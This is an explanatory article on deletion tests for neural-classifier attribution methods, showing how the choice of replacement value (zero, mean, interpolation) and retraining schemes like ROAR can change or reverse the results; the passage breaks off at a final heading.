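# Masking versus interpolating removed input values when testing which inputs a neural classifier relies on

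## What is a deletion test, and why must removed inputs be replaced?

A deletion test checks which parts of an input a trained classifier relies on. A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the readings of a sensor, and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Most image classifiers today are neural networks with millions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone why a given photograph was classified as "goldfish". Researchers therefore use attribution methods, which score each input value by its importance to the classifier's output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture.

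A deletion test checks an attribution method without relying on a person's judgment of its heatmaps. The tester removes the inputs that the method scored highest and measures how far the classifier's performance falls. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an attribution's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model uses, from its plausibility, which is how sensible it looks to a person. An attribution can be plausible without being faithful. For example, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) mentions a classifier that detects cows by the grass around them. A faithful heatmap for that classifier would cover the grass, even though a heatmap covering the cow would look right to a person.

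A neural network needs a number in every input position, so a tester who removes an input must put another number in its place. This number is called the replacement value, and choosing a different one can reverse the result of the test.

### The procedure

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, gave the test a general form for images. It runs as follows:

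1. Apply the attribution method to an image, which gives a score for every pixel or small region.
2. Sort the regions by score into an order r₁, r₂, …, r_L.
3. Start from the intact image x⁽⁰⁾. Remove r₁ to get x⁽¹⁾, then remove r₂ as well to get x⁽²⁾, and so on.
4. After each step, record the classifier's output for the class in question, or its accuracy over a whole test set.
5. Plot the record against the share removed, and reduce the curve to one number by taking an area.

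In their experiments, each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels. They removed the first 100 regions, or 15.7% of each image, from 5,040 images per dataset. They summarized the results with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the drop f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) averaged over the steps k = 0 to L and over all the images. A large AOPC means the output fell early. Petsiuk and colleagues use the area under the curve instead, so a smaller value is better.

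Nielsen and colleagues ran a deletion test on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They removed pixels in steps of 5% up to 45%, filled each gap with the mean of its colour channel, and recorded accuracy at every step. They also ran the test with random noise in place of a heatmap. A comparison like this is necessary because accuracy falls as pixels are removed in any order, so an attribution method should be credited only for the drop beyond what random removal causes.

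The order above is called most-relevant-first. The tester can also remove the lowest-scoring inputs first, which is called least-relevant-first. With a good ranking, the curve should drop steeply at once in the first case and stay flat for as long as possible in the second. A catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, links the first order to correctness (whether the prediction needs the high-scoring inputs) and the second to completeness (whether those inputs are enough on their own to maintain the prediction). Some researchers run both and report the area between the two curves. With attribution methods that give negative scores, the least-relevant-first curve may rise at the start, since the lowest-scoring inputs can be evidence against the class.

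An insertion test starts with every input removed and restores the most relevant ones first. It produces the same images as a least-relevant-first deletion test, in reverse order, if both use the same replacement values. In practice, they often don't. Petsiuk and colleagues delete to a constant value but insert into a blurred copy of the image. They don't blur for deletion because a good classifier can infer the detail in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the output hardly drops. They don't insert into a plain canvas because this creates sharp outlines, and the classifier may label an oval patch "balloon". They based each choice on how the replacement affects the curve rather than on what an absent pixel should look like.

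Reducing the curve to one number also hides its shape. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) compared two attribution methods on a network that reads handwritten digits, setting one pixel after another to zero. Occlusion-1 scores a pixel by how much the output drops when only that pixel is set to zero. Integrated Gradients averages the output's gradient along a straight line from a reference image, here all zeros, to the real one. Removing pixels in the Occlusion-1 order changed the output faster at first, but the Integrated Gradients order overtook it after about 20 pixels. They attribute this to the pixels in the empty middle of a "0", which matter little individually but a lot together. Also, no ranking can beat Occlusion-1 at the first step of the test, because its scores are the drops in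 output that this step measures.

### Why a network cannot take an empty input

The first layer of a typical network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, and the network has no way to skip an input. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain that a classifier f is defined only on complete inputs. Describing its output without some inputs requires a different function F, defined on subsets of the inputs. F must agree with f when every input is present, and its value must not depend on the inputs left out. Training does not produce F, so the researcher has to build it from f, and there are many ways to do so. Covert, Lundberg and Lee count 26 explanation methods that rely on this kind of simulated removal.

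Zero is the usual first choice of replacement, and a reasonable one, because it adds nothing to the weighted sum. Ancona and colleagues point out that if a network has no additive constants and its activation functions pass through the origin, an all-zero input produces an output of zero for every class. But they also note that the replacement has to be a legal input value, so the network cannot distinguish it from a real reading of the same value. For example, a network cannot tell whether a black pixel was deleted or shows part of the night sky.

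Language models are a partial exception because their inputs vary in length. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining language models that classify rows of a table, includes a deletion test that removes a feature's words from the prompt and tracks the probability of the originally predicted class. This test needs no replacement value, though the shortened prompt is still a different kind of input from a complete row.

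In all other cases, the tester chooses from a few types of replacement method. With each type, a mask with one bit per input records which inputs were removed.

- Zero: every removed position gets the number 0.
- Mean: each removed position gets its average over the dataset, or the average of its colour channel. Zero and mean are both forms of masking, that is, of filling with a fixed value that does not depend on the inputs kept.
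- Blur: a smoothed copy of the image fills the gap. Covert and colleagues note that this is not strictly removal, because the smoothed values still depend on the removed ones, and something as large as a mountain survives the blurring.
- Noise: random numbers fill the gap. Samek and colleagues drew them from a uniform distribution, on the reasoning that a region is relevant if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.
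- Interpolation: the removed value becomes a weighted average of neighbouring inputs, sometimes with a little noise on top.
- Generated values: a second model, trained to produce realistic data, invents content that fits the inputs kept.
- Learned values: an optimisation procedure searches for the number that best serves as "nothing here". Such a number is a learned baseline.

A tester can also draw many replacements and average the classifier's output over them, as the popular attribution method SHAP does. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary number, but it requires many more runs of the classifier, and the tester must still choose which distribution to draw from.

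### A worked example

Suppose a classifier computes the score 2a + b for some class. When a = 2 and b = 3, the score is 7, and we want to know how much each input matters to that score.

Suppose a classifier's score is 2a + b, with a = 2 and b = 3. Replacing a with zero lowers the score by 4, and replacing b with zero lowers it by 3, so a looks more important. If the replacements are instead the dataset means, 1.5 for a and 1 for b, removing a lowers the score by 2 × (2 − 1.5) = 1 and removing b lowers it by 3 − 1 = 2, so b looks more important. If the replacements are interpolated from neighbouring inputs and both equal 2, removing a doesn't change the score and removing b lowers it by 1.

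| Replacement | Value for a | Value for b | Drop when a goes | Drop when b goes | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | a matters more |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | b matters more |
| Interpolation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | a looks unused |

Every row uses the same classifier and the same input. For any linear score, the drop equals the input's weight times the difference between its actual value and its replacement. Ancona and colleagues derive the case where the replacement is zero, so the drop is the weight times the value. An input therefore looks important when its weight is large and its value is far from its replacement. In a real network, the drop also depends on how the other removed inputs were replaced, because the layers are not linear.

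The choice of replacement value can also reverse the ranking of attribution methods when they are compared by the area under their deletion curves. A smaller area is better. Suppose one method ranks a first and another ranks b first. With zeros, the first method's curve runs 7, 3, 0 and the second's runs 7, 4, 0. With the removed share running from 0 to 1, the areas are 3.25 and 3.75, so the first method wins. With means, the curves are 7, 6, 4 and 7, 5, 4, and the areas are 5.75 and 5.25, so the second method wins. A published ranking of attribution methods could reverse in the same way even if the arithmetic is correct.

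Each row is correct relative to its own reference, the input that the original is compared with. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution depends on such a reference. They list an all-zero input, the population mean, a sample from the training data and a blurred image among the common choices, and ask authors to report which one they used. They are writing about attribution methods, but a deletion test needs a reference just as much.

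Current work has not settled on one replacement value. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, describe a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models, and they test its attributions by setting removed inputs to their training mean, which is zero because the data are normalised. The model they test forecasts quantities such as temperature and rainfall rather than classes, so they record how far the forecast moves instead of a class score. Removing inputs in the order given by Integrated Gradients moved the forecast more than removing them at random. Integrated Gradients used the climatological mean of each field as its reference, so the attributions and the test define an absent input in nearly the same way. Their agreement is therefore evidence about departures from average weather, but weaker evidence about anything else.

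*H-Sets* (2026), a study of image classifiers, removes the most relevant pixels first and replaces them by noisy linear interpolation, on the grounds that the older deletion and insertion tests introduce artefacts. Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, tried several replacement values on one classifier. Their model cuts a recording into segments and describes each segment by a set of shares that sum to one. No segment could have a description made up entirely of zeros, so they repeated the test with equal shares and with the training mean. The dataset consisted of electrical brain recordings, and the task was to tell seizures from everything else. With equal shares, the areas under the accuracy curve (lower is better) were 0.7514 for their own ranking, 0.7634 for a gradient-based one and 0.7879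 for random order. Both rankings also beat random order with the training mean. The gaps are small, but the result is more convincing because it holds under both replacements.

### Two questions behind one procedure

Researchers use deletion tests to answer two different questions, and the papers do not always say which.

One question is which inputs the original trained classifier uses. To answer it, the tester runs the classifier on the altered inputs without changing its weights. A fall in accuracy is then evidence that the classifier relies on what was removed, but accuracy may also fall simply because the altered inputs look unlike the training data, a difference known as distribution shift.

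The second question is what information about the class remains in the data after the removal, for any model that might use it. To answer it, the tester trains a verification model on the altered inputs and measures its accuracy. Nielsen and colleagues object that this evaluates the attributions on a model they were never meant to explain. Their objection is fair if the tester is asking the first question, but it is irrelevant to the second.

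Testing the original classifier and testing a retrained one can give different answers without either being wrong. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, and a classifier has learned to use only the first. If the first sensor is deleted, the original classifier fails, but a new model trained on the remaining inputs does as well as before because the second sensor holds the same information. Researchers have moved back and forth between the two set-ups. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) recounts how the ROAR benchmark introduced retraining to deal with distribution shift, and how the later ROAD benchmark replaced retraining with imputation because the shape of the removed area can give away the class.

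In the last row of the table, interpolation produced a drop of zero for a, the input with the larger weight. This does not mean that the original classifier ignores a, since changing a by one unit moves the score by two. The drop was zero because the neighbours were enough to restore a exactly, so deleting it removed no information. When a tester fills gaps by interpolation and leaves the classifier unchanged, the drop depends on both how the classifier uses the input and how much information the deletion removed. The size of the drop alone does not show how much each contributes.

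## What goes wrong when removed inputs are set to zero or to the mean?

Setting a removed input to zero or to the mean avoids the problem in the last row of the worked example, where interpolation rebuilt the input from its neighbours. But the original classifier, with its weights unchanged, then receives a number that did not come from the image or recording, and its output responds to that number as well as to the loss of the input.

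When data are normalised to an average of zero, setting an input to zero is the same as setting it to the mean. But in a photograph with raw pixel values, zero is black and the mean is a dull greyish brown.

### What the fixed value adds to the drop

Let f(x) be the classifier's output for the intact input and f(x′) its output after the replacement. Let v be the average output over all the realistic inputs that share the values the tester kept. The drop then splits into two parts:

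f(x) − f(x′) = (f(x) − v) + (v − f(x′))

The part f(x) − v is due to the content the tester removed, and v − f(x′) is due to the replacement value. Suppose a classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.90, the average over realistic ways of filling the gap (v) is 0.85, and a black square in the gap lowers the output to 0.30. The tester records a drop of 0.60, of which 0.05 is due to the missing content and 0.55 to the black square. The tester sees only the total, because nobody can compute v exactly without every realistic way of filling the gap.

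One reason for a large replacement effect is distribution shift. Photographs rarely contain flat black squares with straight edges, so training does not prepare the classifier for them. Comparing the result with random removal, as Nielsen and colleagues did, corrects for this only while the prediction can still get worse. If a few randomly placed black squares already ruin the prediction, removing inputs in the order given by a good ranking cannot make it much worse.

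The replacement value can also be evidence for a particular class. Suppose a classifier takes four vibration readings from a machine, adds up their absolute values, and predicts "fault" if the total is above 3. One recording reads 2, −2, 1, −1. Its total is 6, so the prediction is "fault", and setting the two largest readings to zero lowers the total to 2 and changes the prediction to "normal". Another recording reads 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0. Its total is 1.5, so the prediction is "normal". Zeros can only lower this total, so no order of removal will change the prediction, and even a perfect attribution gets no credit. If the tester uses 2 as the replacement value instead, the second recording can change to "fault", but the first can no longer change to "normal".

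Another problem is that replacing an input with zero has no effect if the input is already zero, like the last reading of the second recording, however much weight the classifier gives it. Replacing a black pixel with black also changes nothing, so this kind of test can't show whether a classifier relies on a dark pupil. Replacement with the mean has the same weakness for values close to the mean, such as a normal blood pressure that leads a model to predict "healthy".

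Setting removed pixels to black does not change pixels that are already black, so a deletion test cannot show whether the classifier relies on them. The attribution method may have the same problem. Integrated Gradients multiplies each input's averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the reference, so with a black reference every black pixel scores exactly zero. A deletion test that also uses black will then appear to confirm that these pixels do not matter. Repeating the test with a second constant reveals the problem, because no pixel can equal both constants.

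### Black patches and unrelated classes

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how far fixed values push an image classifier towards the wrong classes, an effect they call missingness bias. Their main comparison used two networks of similar size trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a complete grid of pixels. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set. They removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 validation images, each of which holds 196 such squares. For ResNet-50 they painted the squares black, and for ViT-S they left them out of the input.

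Patches were removed from images in random order, most salient first or least salient first, using the same ResNet-50 saliency map for both ResNet-50 and ViT-S. For a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle" after random removal, "jigsaw puzzle" after the least salient patches were removed, and "cliff dwelling" after the most salient were removed. A grid of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, so the "crossword puzzle" prediction fits the pattern of the gaps better than it fits the worm. ViT-S still predicted "flatworm" in the first two cases but changed to "sea slug" in the third.

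The same drift appeared across the whole set of images. ResNet-50's predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes on intact images, but with half of each image blacked out at random, they were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image blacked out, its predictions were already largely unrelated to the original ones, judged by how close the class names are in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. ViT-S continued to predict related classes.

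ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. This is the clearest evidence that the black squares were responsible, because if the drop came from lost content, removing background patches should have left most predictions unchanged for a while. The saliency map is only a rough guide to what the network uses, so some of the "unimportant" patches may have mattered, but that would hardly explain why the network classified so many photographs as mazes and cartons.

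Using the mean instead of black did not help. In their appendices, Jain and colleagues report results that closely matched those for black when they replaced patches with the average ImageNet colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for every pixel. They found the same pattern in ResNet-18, Inception-v3, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. Very large patches reduced the effect, as did blurring, but blurring left enough content that a person could still roughly name the object in a completely blurred photograph.

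Jain and colleagues also tested whether object classifiers rely on the people in a picture, using 21,634 photographs containing people from MS-COCO, a collection with labelled objects. Blacking out the people changed ResNet-50's predictions about the other objects more often than leaving out the patches containing them changed ViT-S's. A tester who saw only the ResNet-50 result might conclude that the network recognises bicycles partly by their riders, when some of the change came from the black shapes.

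The bias also made a deletion test useless for comparing attributions. LIME, an attribution method, estimates what each patch contributes by switching off random groups of patches, recording the output each time, and fitting a linear model to the results. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches according to four rankings. Three came from LIME, applied to the network under test, to the same architecture trained from a different random start, and to the other architecture. The fourth was random. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so LIME's explanation of the network under test did no better than the random ranking.

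Because LIME also replaces patches to compute its scores, the LIME rankings may have been poor or the test may have been unable to recognise good ones, and there is evidence for both. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours, the agreement was only slightly better than between random rankings. But the test also failed to distinguish random rankings from those made by a different technique, which searches directly for a small set of patches that the prediction needs. The test did separate the four rankings after training that included images with half the patches blacked out, but that training produced a different network.

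### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

A vision transformer lets researchers remove part of an image without substituting other values. It first turns each 16-by-16-pixel patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. Its self-attention layers then combine information across any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues computed all the tokens, discarded those of the removed patches, and passed the rest on with their positions unchanged. If a region did not line up with the patch borders, they discarded the token of every patch it touched, which removed slightly more than intended.

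When tokens were dropped in this way, ViT-S still predicted a nearly even spread of classes with half the image removed. The four rankings also fell in the order one would expect from a working test. LIME's explanation of ViT-S itself changed predictions fastest, the explanation from a differently initialised ViT-S came second, and the ResNet-50 and random rankings changed predictions very little.

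Dropping tokens accounted for only part of the improvement. When Jain and colleagues painted the patches black for both models, ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced its bias further. The main comparison therefore reflects differences in both architecture and how patches are removed.

ViT-S had also been trained on complete images, so removing tokens is itself a distribution shift. The shift seems to have been mild, since the network responded to removal in much the same way after Jain and colleagues retrained it with half the tokens missing.

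This remedy does not work for a ResNet, because testing a transformer instead shows only which inputs the transformer uses. For convolutional networks, *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) proposed layer masking, which carries the mask through the network and adjusts the input of every layer so that the removed region has little influence. With layer masking, a ResNet-50 kept its ImageNet accuracy above 70% when up to half of the 16 by 16 patches were removed at random. Unlike dropping tokens, which removes only whole patches, layer masking can remove individual pixels, but it requires access to the network's internal layers.

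### Scores that depend on the predicted class

Missingness bias in photographs shifts predictions towards classes that few test images belong to. When there are only two classes, any shift towards one makes the deletion test easier to pass for one half of the data than for the other. Many problems involving time series, which are readings taken in sequence, have only two classes.

Earlier work on time series suggested that no single replacement value suits all inputs. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) compared 16 ways of replacing values, including zero, the mean, the highest and lowest values in the dataset, and numbers outside the normal range. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) report in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* that in most datasets in that line of work, no more than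 about 60% of samples changed predicted class, whatever the replacement.

Baer and colleagues asked whether the unaffected samples belonged mostly to particular classes. They trained a time-series ResNet and an InceptionTime network on three public datasets with two classes each (FordA, FordB and Wafer) and one with seven (ElectricDevices). They computed five kinds of attribution for 300 test recordings per class, and removed readings in steps of 2% until half were gone. Their replacements were zero, the average of a short stretch of the recording, two kinds of random noise, two transformations that flip the signal, and nine constants from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. The data were standardised, so a constant of 1 is one standard deviation above the mean.

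Their measure is the degradation score, the average gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves for the probability of the class. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the order of removal made no difference. They then subtract a penalty for unequal treatment of the classes. With two classes whose average scores are D₀ and D₁, the adjusted score is

(D₀ + D₁)/2 − |D₀ − D₁|/2

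if the classes are equally large and the penalty has full weight. This expression is simply the smaller of D₀ and D₁. The published averages and adjusted scores therefore make it possible to work out the scores of both classes. The table does this for InceptionTime and Feature Occlusion, an attribution method that replaces inputs and records the change in output.

| Dataset | Replacement | Average score | Weaker class | Stronger class |
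|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB | Zero | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer | Zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |
| FordA | Gaussian noise | 0.141 | 0.002 | 0.280 |
| FordB | Gaussian noise | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.338 |
| Wafer | Gaussian noise | −0.204 | −0.419 | 0.011 |

On FordA with zeros, the order of removal had a strong effect in one class and none in the other, although the average of 0.205 looks like moderate success for every recording. On Wafer, the same attributions for the same classifier look good with zeros and worse than random with noise. Baer and colleagues found that the replacements with the best averages often had the largest differences between classes.

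Unequal class sizes can make the average even more misleading. In the Wafer test set, 89% of the recordings belong to one class. Averaging over the test set with these proportions would have given zeros a score of about 0.48 if the larger class has the higher score, and about 0.07 if it has the lower one.

No single constant worked best across all datasets and attribution methods. A value of 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores on FordA and FordB, while on Wafer the best constant varied with the attribution method. For Feature Occlusion on Wafer with InceptionTime, the adjusted score was −0.423 with a constant of −1.5 and 0.056 with a constant of 1. Negative constants mostly gave negative adjusted scores, meaning that in at least one class, removing the "least relevant" readings did more damage than removing the "most relevant" ones.

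Baer and colleagues suspect that the classifiers learned to associate certain values with certain classes, as in the vibration example. But their data cannot rule out that the attribution methods actually work better for one class. The adjusted score cannot distinguish between these explanations because it only measures the difference.

To separate the two explanations, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, built data with evidence at known positions. Each series had 150 steps of random noise, with a pattern added at a random place. The pattern was a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a slope. The classes differed either in the height of the pattern (1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1) or in its length (30 steps and 60 steps), which gave eight datasets. The researchers scored each attribution by how well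 it located the pattern, and separately by a deletion test that replaced values with zeros or noise.

The attributions located the pattern better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the deletion test gave better scores to class 0 in six of the eight, so it usually favoured the class with the worse attributions. Within each dataset and class, the average correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

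The effect of replacing inputs with zeros can depend heavily on the classifier. On one of their datasets, which has slopes of different heights, Integrated Gradients received degradation scores of 0.446 for class 0 and 0.051 for class 1 on the ResNet, but −0.011 and 0.718 on InceptionTime. The attributions had located the slope better for class 1 on both networks. Since the data, attribution method and replacement value were the same, the reversal must come from how each trained network responds to the altered series. A tester therefore cannot predict which class will score lower from the data and the replacement value alone.

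The synthetic study has two weaknesses. Baer and colleagues counted an attribution as correct if it covered the whole pattern, but a network may need only the point where a raised level begins. In the datasets with patterns of different lengths, they also replaced 60 steps in class 1 but 30 in class 0, so the test differed between the classes. The datasets that varied only the height do not have this problem.

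### When an absence is the finding

In medical images, a low value can be the sign of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of oesophageal manometry, which records pressure along the gullet during swallowing. In some patients the normal wave of pressure is missing, and the image shows low values where the wave should be. Setting that region to zero doesn't remove the sign of disease, and setting a healthy region to zero can make it look diseased. A collapsed lung on a chest X-ray can raise the same problem, because it is identified partly by a missing boundary or contrast.

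Geiger and colleagues compared reference inputs for Integrated Gradients and considered judging the results with deletion tests, which they call ablation tests. They used manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans, all with expert outlines of the diseased area. They removed either the highest-scoring pixels or a growing square around the centre of the attribution. They filled the gaps with the mean of the image, the midpoint between its lowest and highest values, or the average of all the healthy training images at the same position.

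They rejected the tests as a measure of attribution quality for their purpose, for two reasons. First, the results changed with the replacement value, and they had no criterion for which value to trust. Second, the tests failed a check using a map with no medically false attributions. They made this map by taking the Integrated Gradients map made with an all-zero reference and setting every score outside the expert outline to zero. It should have produced some of the fastest drops in the classifier's confidence, but it did not do so consistently on any of the three datasets.

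The first reason counts against any deletion test in this setting, but the second depends on what the test is for. A classifier may use information outside the diseased area, such as a change in the surrounding tissue or a mark left by the scanner, and a faithful attribution should then point outside the outline. A map restricted to the outline would do badly even in a good deletion test. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this case from distribution shift. They wanted to know whether attributions were medically meaningful, which can be tested more directly by comparing them with the outlines. Their check does not settle the matter for someone who wants to know what the classifier relies on.

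Filling the gaps with the average healthy image, which seems the natural choice for medical images, did not solve the problem either. An average over many patients is blurred and does not align with the anatomy of the patient being examined, so the filled patch still looks out of place.

### Correcting the classifier's outputs

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the classifier's outputs without changing the replacement value or the classifier itself. Their motivating example is a vision transformer that sorts brain scans into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". Blacking out irrelevant patches moved its predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour remained visible. This also happened when the researchers left the central patches intact, where a tumour is most likely to be.

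They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on altered inputs with how often it does so on intact ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p′(c) log( p′(c) / p(c) ),

where p(c) is the share of intact inputs that the classifier assigns to class c and p′(c) is the share of altered inputs. It is zero when the shares are the same. For scale, with natural logarithms, a two-class model that goes from an even split to 78% against 22% scores about 0.17.

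The correction, called MCal, replaces the raw class scores z with Wz + b, where W is an m by m matrix and b is a vector of length m for m classes. The researchers run the frozen classifier on pairs of intact and altered inputs and fit W and b so that the corrected scores for the altered input match the class predicted for the intact one. This fitting problem has no inferior local optima. Because the bias grows with the share of inputs removed, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each share.

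The correction is small and quick to fit when there are few classes. It has m² + m numbers for m classes, which is 20 for the four classes of brain scan, and the fitting runs that the researchers timed took five seconds or less. It uses the classifier's raw scores and doesn't need access to its weights. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the count rises to 1,001,000, and the correction may fit its training examples but fail on new ones. Sridhar and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on large values, or using a version that only rescales and shifts each class score separately.

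The tests of MCal covered three medical image datasets, two sets of medical exam questions and three medical tables, with a different type of model for each kind of data. On one of the image datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Replacing patches with the mean colour instead of black reduced it only to 0.097, and blocking the removed patches inside the transformer, following Jain and colleagues, only to 0.150. This last result suggests that leaving patches out does not reliably remove the bias for every transformer and dataset. MCal often did better than retraining the model on altered inputs, but retraining did better on the brain scans, and using a single correction for all removal shares usually did worse than retraining. MCal also raised accuracy on altered inputs without lowering it on intact ones.

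A model can score low on this measure and still get many individual predictions wrong. If a dataset has two equally large classes, a model that guesses at random on altered inputs predicts each class in the right proportion and scores zero. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence that the correction works.

The correction Wz + b is also limited because it depends on the input only through the class scores. If black patches cause the classifier to give the same scores to a scan with a visible tumour and a scan without one, no choice of W and b can separate them. It cannot help either when a removed input already equals the replacement value. Sridhar and colleagues chose patches without regard to their content, and some patches in the brain scans were already black, so blacking out half of the patches in those scans changed, on average, less than half of the image.

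The way the researchers fit MCal's correction causes a more serious problem for a deletion test. They fit it so that the corrected scores match the original prediction even when the removed patches contained the tumour, which teaches the correction to undo some of the legitimate drop along with the false one. They count a smaller response to the removal of top-ranked inputs as an improvement in robustness, whereas a deletion test credits a ranking for a large response. They also fit the correction on patches removed at random, but an attribution method tends to remove patches in clusters, which may produce a different bias. A test that uses MCal measures the classifier and the correction together, so running the uncorrected classifier as well would show how much of the result the correction accounts for.

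## What does training a verification model change?

Training a verification model on inputs that already contain the replacement values addresses distribution shift more thoroughly than correcting the classifier's outputs. Grey patches, for example, are then part of the verification model's training distribution, but this model may rely on different inputs from the original classifier.

### Remove and retrain

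Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known test of this kind, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the intact images.
2. Apply the attribution method to every training image and every test image, and rank the pixels of each image by score.
3. In every image, replace the top-scored share of pixels with the mean of their colour channel.
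4. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Do the same with pixels removed at random, and compare.

An attribution method does well if removing the pixels it ranks highest lowers accuracy more than removing random pixels does. ROAR requires training a new network for every attribution method and every share of pixels removed, whereas training on random masks is done only once.

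Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). On intact images, the networks had accuracies of 76.68%, 66.65% and 84.54%. They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each condition. As a second control, they ranked pixels with a Sobel filter, which finds edges in the image without using the network. The table gives retrained accuracy in per cent with 90% of the pixels removed, so lower is better.

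| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The gradient method scores a pixel by how fast the output changes with it, and Guided Backprop is a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Both methods and Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal. The gap was smaller when fewer pixels were removed, and at 10% Guided Backprop slightly beat random removal on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients and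 VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did not beat random removal at 90%.

*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) applies this kind of test to models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Retraining without the features that an attribution method ranked highest lowered performance more than retraining without random features, on both datasets and for every number of removed features tried. With a table of features, a tester can drop whole columns before retraining and doesn't need a replacement value.

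### What retraining repairs

Random removal shows the effect of distribution shift most clearly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original classifier's accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original classifier's drop therefore occurred because the images looked unfamiliar, since the remaining pixels still held enough information to name the object in most of them.

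The high accuracy after retraining also shows how well a network can learn to compensate for scattered gaps. A random tenth of a photograph's pixels still roughly shows the whole picture, and neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A verification model can therefore learn to fill the gaps from nearby pixels, even though the tester replaced the missing ones with a constant. In that sense, masking followed by retraining may let the network do its own interpolation.

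Statisticians have made a similar case for retraining. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) criticises the common practice of shuffling one input's values across examples and measuring how much a fixed model's error grows. (This is Giles Hooker; Sara Hooker wrote the ROAR paper.) If a model takes both sex and pregnancy as inputs, shuffling produces pregnant men, and the result depends on how the model extrapolates to cases unlike its training data. In a simulation with two strongly correlated inputs, shuffling ranked those two above three other inputs with the same true weight when the model was a random forest or neural network. This did not happen with linear models, which extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear. Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives, including removing the input and refitting the model.

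Sara Hooker and her colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which four carried information about the class. They removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, an order that should be the worst possible ranking. A linear classifier's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the bad ranking look good, but with retraining it held steady until they started removing the informative inputs.

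They took this as evidence that a test without retraining gives the wrong answer. However, their formula adds the same random disturbance to all 16 inputs, at a different strength in each, and the disturbance is typically about ten times as strong as the class signal. A linear classifier fitted to all the inputs can estimate the disturbance from the 12 "uninformative" ones and subtract it. It therefore relies on those inputs, and the fall in its accuracy at least partly reflects that reliance. The verification model does well without them because it can learn to cancel the disturbance using only the four informative inputs.

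### Two copies of the same input

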